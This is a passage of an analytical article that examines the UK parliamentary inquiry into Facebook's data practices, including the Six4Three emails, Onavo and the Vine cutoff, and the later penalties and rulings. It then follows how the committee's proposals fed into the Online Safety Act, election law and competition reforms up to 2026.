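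Even without a fixed price, money influenced individual decisions. In August 2013, while discussing special access for the Royal Bank of Canada, one Facebook employee asked whether there was "budget tied specifically to this integration". A colleague replied that it would be one of the biggest campaigns of its kind ever in Canada. In emails from March 2015, Facebook discussed both new APIs for the dating app Tinder and its own wish to use the name "Moments", which Tinder had protected. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook weighed advertising spending and other benefits when deciding which apps would keep their data, and that it punished rule-breaking developers according to their value to the company.

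Whether this amounts to selling data depends on what "selling" means. Facebook insisted that it had never sold people's data, and the committee called Zuckerberg's version of that statement "simply untrue". None of the emails the committee quoted records a sale of data for cash, but they show Facebook treating access as something to trade, which makes its denial narrower than it sounds.

### Reciprocity, phone records and competitors

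Facebook made reciprocity a policy, but not the fee. Its 2013 rules required apps that used its data to let people share their experiences back to Facebook. An app that read which songs someone had listened to, for example, had to let that person post their listening from the app. Zuckerberg gave the commercial reason in his November email, writing that however useful a developer's app was to everyone else, "it's not good for us unless people also share back". Facebook pointed out that users could choose whether to share. The committee replied, in effect, that people logging in to an app did not understand how much data was moving in either direction.

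In February 2015 Facebook staff discussed an Android update that would collect records of calls and texts. One employee, Michael LeBeau, called it "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective". Another, Yul Kwon, wrote that if the app requested only permission to read the call log, Facebook might be able to upgrade users without showing them Android's permission screen. The digital rights group EFF saw this as a plan to coerce people into accepting a more intrusive app. Facebook answered that it asked for consent inside its own app, and LeBeau's email does mention an opt-in screen there. The committee's charge that Facebook wanted to make the feature as hard as possible to notice is therefore too strong, but staff were plainly interested in avoiding Android's permission screen, which Facebook did not control.

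Facebook learned about rival apps through Onavo, an Israeli company it bought in 2013. Onavo offered a free virtual private network, a service that hides a user's internet address, and promoted it as a way to keep data safe. The app also recorded which apps people used and how often. Slides from spring 2013 used Onavo's figures to compare services such as Vine, Twitter, Path and Tumblr. The committee called this spying. Facebook said it told people about the collection before they downloaded the app and again on the first screen. The App Store description disclosed it behind a "Read More" button. Apple removed Onavo from its store in August 2018 for breaking its rules on data collection.

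The clearest example of Facebook acting against a competitor is its treatment of Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos, which let new users find people they knew through Facebook. On 24 January 2013, the day Vine launched, Justin Osofsky of Facebook proposed shutting off the app's access to users' Facebook friends unless anyone objected. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." A memo on platform policy had already ruled out giving access to a few developers who were building rival networks, no matter how much money or data they offered.

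Facebook defended this as an ordinary restriction on apps that copied its main functions. It said that YouTube, Twitter, Snap and Apple had similar rules, and announced that it was dropping its own. The committee claimed that losing data "inevitably" led to the failure of the businesses affected. Twitter didn't announce Vine's closure until October 2016, more than three years after Vine lost access, so something else probably contributed.

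### The charges and the reply

The committee made its main accusation in paragraph 136 of the final report, writing that it was "evident" that Facebook "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws". In paragraph 139 it used the phrase that made headlines, saying that companies like Facebook "should not be allowed to behave like 'digital gangsters'" who think themselves beyond the law.

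A few paragraphs earlier, the report discusses the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 US law aimed at organised crime that also allows civil claims against businesses. A questioner had asked Allan whether Facebook might have broken the act by conspiring to damage other companies. Allan said no and described his colleagues as people who wanted to build a successful business. The committee explained the law but did not conclude that Facebook had broken it, so "gangsters" was an insult rather than a legal finding.

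Zuckerberg, who had refused three times to appear, responded to the December publication on his Facebook page within four hours. He wrote that the emails were only part of the company's discussions, and that the 2014 change had shut out "sketchy apps" like Kogan's. Some of those apps' developers, he wrote, had then sued to get the data back. In a longer statement, the company said Six4Three had "cherrypicked" the documents.

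The complaint about selection is fair, and the August 2013 document about proxies, which the committee did not quote, supports Facebook's account of its motives. But other papers are evidence against that account. In September 2013 Papamiltiadis remarked that removing friend lists looked like "an indirect way to drive NEKO adoption" (Neko was Facebook's name for its mobile adverts). Facebook probably had both motives. Selection also cannot explain away decisions that Facebook carried out, such as cutting off Vine.

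Zuckerberg's claim about abusive apps is also only partly convincing. The change stopped apps like Kogan's, but after a year's delay and with exceptions. The committee said it had asked Facebook for an example of a business excluded for a serious data breach and had not received one.

The accusation in paragraph 136 also has problems. The committee had not heard Facebook's defence to a specific charge, as a court would, and it did not say which competition law Facebook had broken. In the same paragraph it asked the ICO to investigate Facebook's platform. In paragraph 139 it asked the competition regulator to find out whether Facebook had been involved in anti-competitive practices at all, which is inconsistent with calling the violations evident. The Justice Department, which had far more evidence, was more careful about Facebook's state of mind, alleging that the company "knew or should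 have known" that it was violating the 2012 order.

The privacy and competition complaints also conflict. Six4Three's app, Pikinis, searched for swimwear photographs of people who had not necessarily heard of it. Closing the app's access protected those people but ruined its business. The committee condemned Facebook both for letting developers have friends' data and for then denying it to Six4Three. It could have avoided this contradiction by concentrating on the exceptions Facebook made for valuable partners. If Facebook closed access for privacy reasons but kept it open for those partners, it harmed both the friends whose data was still shared and the developers who had to compete without it.

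### Penalties and court rulings since

Facebook's first penalty came in October 2018, before Collins obtained the Six4Three documents, and was unrelated to them. The ICO fined the company £500,000 for letting apps harvest data without informed consent and failing to keep it secure. The fine was the maximum under the old law and equal to about five minutes of Facebook's revenue at the time. Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, replied that the offence was exposing the data in the first place. In October 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the fine without admitting liability, and the appeal ended.

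The American penalty was far larger. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept new restrictions and changes to its corporate structure to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. This is the strongest support for the committee's view that Facebook had broken its earlier settlement, although the company settled again and no court tested the allegations. The government's complaint overlaps with the Six4Three documents, most obviously on the $250,000 threshold. It cites internal Facebook documents for the threshold but does not say how investigators got them, and the FTC had the power to demand them from Facebook directly.

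On the same day, the SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, accused Facebook of misleading investors. From 2016 to March 2018, the company had described misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk, though it knew by December 2015 that Kogan had sold such data to Cambridge Analytica.

Many more of the Six4Three papers became public that November, when TechTarget's *Declaration by David Godkin producing 212 sealed exhibits* (2019) published the exhibits that Six4Three's lawyer had filed in California. An index of them, Zuckerberg Files' *six4three v facebook sealed exhibits* (2022), lists email threads from January 2013 about shutting down Twitter's API access and about blocking adverts from the messaging services WeChat, Kakao and Line. The Vine decision was therefore part of a wider discussion about rivals. The larger set still came from one side of a lawsuit, so it did not fully resolve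 Facebook's complaint about selection.

Six4Three's own lawsuit failed on appeal in March 2025 and ended in the California courts that June. The company then filed its *Petition for Writ* (2025), asking the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

The competition charge has fared worst. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and its treatment of rival apps, including Vine. Judge James Boasberg ruled in June 2021 that a general policy of refusing data to competitors was lawful. He did not decide whether cutting off particular apps had been illegal, but ruled that this had happened in 2013, too long ago for the injunction the FTC wanted. In November 2025, after a trial about the purchases, he ruled that the FTC had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, given competition from services such as TikTok and YouTube. No court has upheld the committee's claim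 that Facebook broke competition law, though neither ruling clears everything the company did in 2013.

The privacy charge has fared much better so far. New Mexico refused to join 48 other states in settling with Meta over similar allegations. In September 2026 a jury there found the company liable for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026). The jury counted more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $580 per violation; the state had asked for at least $35 billion. He described Meta's false statements on privacy as "systematically broadcast" (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

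The trial centred on Kogan's quiz, and ABC's account does not mention the Six4Three documents. Meta's lawyers told the jury that the state's evidence was outdated and that five years of investigation had found only one other data breach. After the judgment, the company called the penalty a "tax on speech" and said it would appeal. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reported that legal experts thought the company had strong grounds to seek a reduction.

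## The regulation the committee proposed and what became law

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted a regulator to oversee social media companies, much as Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees British broadcasters. Parliament gave Ofcom that job in the Online Safety Act 2023. The MPs had also asked for a code defining harmful content. The Act instead imposes a duty of care, which obliges companies to assess and reduce risks to their users, and it does not cover most disinformation.

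### The proposed system

Facebook described itself as a platform, meaning that it carried other people's posts and was not responsible for them. A publisher commissions, edits and pays for its content, and is liable for it. The committee thought neither term suited a company whose algorithms decide what each user sees, and in both its reports it proposed a third legal category. Companies in this category would become liable for a harmful post once someone had identified it.

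Sharon White, then Ofcom's chief executive, called the idea "very neat", but the committee never drafted a definition. The proposal would have changed little for illegal posts, because European law already removed a company's protection if it knew about illegal material and failed to take it down. The bigger change would have been liability for posts that were harmful but lawful.

The committee proposed a compulsory Code of Ethics that would define harmful content. Technical experts would write it and an independent regulator would oversee it. Companies would have to act on harmful or illegal posts that users reported, and on those they should easily have found themselves. The code was modelled on the Broadcasting Code, for which Parliament sets broad objectives, such as protecting children, and Ofcom turns them into detailed rules and publishes its decisions when a broadcaster breaks them.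 The comparison is limited because a broadcaster chooses its programmes before anyone sees them, while Facebook had over 2.25 billion users who could post what they liked.

The regulator could demand any relevant information from a company, inspect its algorithms and security, and take up complaints from the public. If a company broke the code, the regulator could start legal proceedings that might lead to a large fine. A levy on technology companies would pay for the regulator and a stronger ICO, just as banks pay for the Financial Conduct Authority.

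The committee had been more cautious in July 2018, when it recommended that the companies write their own global code with help from governments and academics, with legal intervention only if they failed to keep it. The Society for Computers and Law's *Commons Select Committee's Interim Report on Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2018) reproduces these recommendations. By February 2019 the MPs had lost patience with voluntary promises, as had Margot James, the digital minister, who counted at least fifteen voluntary codes since 2008.

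### Data, elections and competition

The committee also wanted privacy law to cover inferred data, meaning characteristics that a company deduces about someone, such as how they are likely to vote. It wrote that the law did not protect such data, but it also quoted the ICO's view that an inference about an identifiable person already counts as personal data. If the ICO is right, the law covers the inferences but not the models that produce them. Someone who sees an advert because Facebook judged them similar to a party's supporters cannot inspect or delete the profile behind that judgement. The interim report had only asked regulators to consider letting people opt out of audiences selected this way. The final report asked the government to study how to extend privacy law to the models.

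On elections, both reports recommended permanent banners on paid political adverts to show who was behind them, a separate category for digital spending, and a longer period of regulated campaigning. They also proposed replacing the Electoral Commission's maximum fine of £20,000 with a percentage of turnover. The final report added a searchable public archive showing who had paid for each political advert and whom it targeted. On competition, both reports recommended that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) audit the social media advertising market. After reading the Six4Three documents, the committee added a request to investigate how Facebook treated other developers.

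In *DCMS Fake News Report*, the media policy scholar Tambini (2018) found the interim recommendations fuzzy. He thought this was to be expected, because an inquiry into fake news had become one about democracy.

### The government's answers

Ministers accepted only three of the interim report's 42 recommendations outright, rejected four and did not respond to nine, according to Sharecast's *Government's response to fake news report 'disappointing', says committee* (2018). They agreed to stop using the term "fake news" and supplied definitions of disinformation and misinformation, as the committee had asked, but ignored the proposals for a new legal category and a code for election advertising. They declined to make digital literacy a "fourth pillar" of education beside reading, writing and maths, because schools already taught it. But Jeremy Wright, the secretary of state, told the MPs that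 a levy was "worth considering".

The government's response to the final report, in May 2019, was more favourable. It agreed that self-regulation had failed and accepted the case for an independent regulator with the power to impose substantial fines, but it rejected the new legal category. According to RPC's *Government response to DCMS report on disinformation and fake news* (2019), the government reasoned that making companies liable for content would not push them to improve their governance and management of risk.

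The government also refused to review the laws protecting elections or to have the new regulator investigate individual complaints, according to SCL's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019). Competition investigations were a matter for the CMA, but ministers wrote to encourage it to look at digital advertising.

### The duty of care

By then the government had chosen a different model. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former government adviser, had been publishing proposals for a duty of care since February 2018, five months before the interim report. They shared their work with Collins's office and formally submitted Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to the DCMS Select Committee Interim Report* (2018) to the committee that November.

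Woods and Perrin based their proposal on health and safety law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes employers responsible for finding the dangers in their own workplaces and doing what is reasonable about them, rather than listing every dangerous machine. Under the proposal, Parliament would name broad kinds of harm. Each large service would measure how much of that harm its design or use was causing, then write and carry out a plan to reduce it. The regulator would check the results and could fine a company that did too little. Woods and Perrin recommended Ofcom as the regulator, partly because creating a new one would be slow. Ofcom had taken three years to set up, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices.

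The committee's final report quoted White's suggestion that a regulator could check whether companies had adequate systems to meet a "duty of care", but recommended a code about content. The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), published that April, put the duty of care first. Companies would follow the regulator's codes of practice or explain how they would achieve the same result differently. Wright told the Commons that "the era of self-regulation of the internet must end", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019).

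Wright later credited Woods and Perrin with persuading him. In the uncorrected transcript of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), he said that a list of dos and don'ts would have gone out of date almost as soon as ministers finished it. The MPs' inquiry made regulation more urgent, and Wright had told them that their report would help with the White Paper, but the central mechanism did not come from the inquiry. Ministers were also under pressure over children's safety after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose Instagram account contained material about suicide and self-harm.

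Collins had more direct influence on the law after the inquiry. The government published a draft bill in May 2021, and he chaired the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined it. The government incorporated 66 of that committee's recommendations and added a duty on the largest services to tackle fraudulent advertising. Collins was the minister responsible for the bill from July to October 2022.

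The bill changed again after he left. In March 2022 a minister had told Parliament that it covered disinformation and "certain types of legal content that is harmful to adults", according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)* (2022). In November the government removed the duties on lawful content for adults, after critics argued that companies would delete legitimate speech to be safe. Instead, the biggest services must enforce their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter out some material, such as posts encouraging self-harm. The bill became law in October 2023.

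| Recommended | Enacted | Dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| New category between platform and publisher | Duties on services that carry users' posts, and on search engines | No new category |
| Compulsory Code of Ethics defining harmful content | Ofcom codes on illegal content and children's safety | No code on lawful content for adults |
| Regulator with access to data and algorithms | Ofcom, with powers to demand information and carry out audits | No rulings on individual complaints |
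| Large fines | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Criminal liability for some senior managers, but not for engineers |
| Levy on technology companies | Fees to cover Ofcom's online safety costs | No technology levy for the ICO or digital literacy |
| Privacy law for models that infer data | Nothing in the Online Safety Act | Left to existing data protection law |
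| Banners, archive and targeting details for political adverts | Digital imprints, under the Elections Act 2022 | No public archive or disclosure of targeting |
| Audit of social media advertising | CMA market study, 2019–2020 | Led to a separate competition law |

The maximum fine is far larger than any the ICO could impose when it penalised Facebook. On the company's 2017 revenue of about $40 billion, it would have been about $4 billion, compared with the £500,000 Facebook paid. Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a company that will not comply.

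### Disinformation and lawful speech

The Act deals with disinformation mainly through two criminal offences. One of these, the false communications offence, applies to someone who, without a reasonable excuse, sends a message they know to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. It does not cover people who believe the falsehood or who lie only to win votes.

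The foreign interference offence, created by the National Security Act 2023, covers people who act for a foreign power and use means such as misrepresentation to interfere in British public life. In Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), the government promised to make it a "priority offence", which platforms must guard against in advance. Of the Online Safety Act's provisions, this one comes closest to addressing the Russian campaigns that had worried the committee. But a platform has to recognise that a foreign state is behind an account, which Facebook had found hard in 2016.

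Opponents of a wider law worry about who decides what is harmful. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) warned that legislating against misinformation would probably have "grave consequences for free speech online" and invite political exploitation. A regulator's code on lawful speech could lead companies to suppress things people may legally say in a newspaper or pub. A company that could be fined for leaving a post up, but not for taking it down, would also tend to delete anything doubtful.

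The committee said little to answer this. It pointed to a German law requiring companies to remove hate speech within 24 hours, and noted that one in six of Facebook's moderators now worked in Germany. It called this "practical evidence that legislation can work". The figure shows that Facebook hired moderators there, but not whether those moderators removed the right posts.

Woods and Perrin had a better answer, which was to regulate systems rather than individual posts. Their regulator would not "be a censor", and individuals could sue only over systemic failures. Some measures do work this way. The committee itself recommended adding "friction", for instance by letting people share an article only after reading all of it. Such a rule slows down true and false stories alike, so nobody has to decide which are true.

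But the distinction is harder to maintain when a regulator has to measure results. Woods and Perrin's own list of harms included the "deliberate circulation of disinformation", and a company cannot tell whether it has reduced that without deciding which posts count. The White Paper had the same difficulty, since it covered disinformation but said that the regulator would not police "truth and accuracy online". Dropping the adult duties largely removed the problem, but also left out most of what the inquiry had set out to study.

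### Elections and competition

Election law reform proceeded separately and slowly. In July 2019 the committee demanded urgent legislation. In its reply, printed in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), the government promised proposals by the end of the year for digital imprints, which tell readers who is behind campaign material. Ministers pointed out that an imprint needs an address and said they were trying to spare politicians from publishing their home addresses. They also complained, fairly, that the committee had not consulted the political parties.

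The Elections Act 2022 introduced the imprints, and campaigners have had to use them since November 2023. They can give a PO box, which solves the address problem. The Act also stopped most foreign groups from spending more than £700 on campaigning in the regulated period before an election. An imprint shows who promoted an advert, but not why a particular voter is seeing it.

That reform left the Electoral Commission's £20,000 limit unchanged. In July 2025 the government announced plans to raise the limit to £500,000. In February 2026 it introduced the Representation of the People Bill, a wider reform that would also lower the voting age to 16.

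The committee got more of what it wanted on competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a study of online platforms and digital advertising in July 2019 and reported a year later that Google had over 90% of British search advertising and Facebook over half of display advertising. The CMA asked for new powers, which Parliament granted in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can now designate a company as having "strategic market status" and set rules for its conduct. It first used this power in October 2025, when it designated Google and Apple. In a separate case, Meta promised in 2023 to limit its use of advertisers' data to develop competing products. None of these measures settled whether Facebook had treated app developers unlawfully in 2013.

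### How the Act is working

Children's safety, a minor theme of the inquiry, has become the main test of the Act. In 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. That is a poor result, but it does not prove that the duties had no effect. Wright told the Lords committee on 3 November that harms might be multiplying while regulation tried to keep pace, and if so, exposure might have risen without the Act.

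Wright, Woods and Collins all defended the duty of care at that hearing and put much of the blame on how Ofcom had applied it. Wright said that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Woods said that Ofcom's codes concentrated on things the Act specifically mentioned, such as taking down illegal posts and checking ages, but she had expected Ofcom to go further into how services are designed. She added that the system was still hard to judge because enforcement had only just begun. All three had helped to create the law, and Wright admitted that he was not its most impartial observer.

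Collins made the most specific complaint, saying that Ofcom had told the Lords committee in writing that platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for illegal content. He thought this contradicted section 10 of the Act, which requires services to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content. He contrasted section 10 with Canada's new Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out a duty to scan.

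The wording partly supports Collins, because a company cannot prevent people from seeing a post if it always waits for a complaint. But "proportionate" leaves room to argue about how much scanning a service must do, and for which offences.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, had given a different account two weeks earlier in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said that Ofcom had hired 450 people for online safety and had to write its codes before it could enforce them. Meta had sued it three times, and that week two Ofcom representatives were in court against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. Cheshire accepted that people saw Ofcom as slow, but said it would not take "stupid" risks in important cases. It might ask the government for more powers where it reached the limits of the Act, though Wright and Collins would presumably want it to use its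 existing powers first.

### Disinformation returns to Parliament

False claims about the killer of three girls in Southport helped set off riots across England in the summer of 2024. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the spread of those claims, even if fully in force. It recommended legislation on generative AI. It also recommended a new body to oversee digital advertising, because the advertising system lets people make money from harmful and misleading posts. The MPs on the disinformation inquiry had heard similar evidence in 2018 about platforms that profit from attention.

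The government's reply appeared that October in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The law firm Wiggin called the reply "short on commitments" and noted that much of it defended Ofcom. In May 2026 the committee urged ministers to reconsider the report and legislate in the new session, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

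Ministers have been more willing to act against disinformation from foreign states. In March 2026 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee recommended a national centre to counter disinformation, after studying those in France and Sweden. The government at first agreed only in part and wanted to wait for the Rycroft Review of foreign financial interference in politics. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) reported that in September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information warfare by hostile states.

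The centre could give platforms the attributions they need to apply the foreign interference offence. It would not deal with falsehoods that begin in Britain, and the announcement did not revive the 2019 call to investigate past votes. Richard Foord, a member of the committee, wants the centre to work in public, have a statutory basis and be accountable to Parliament.
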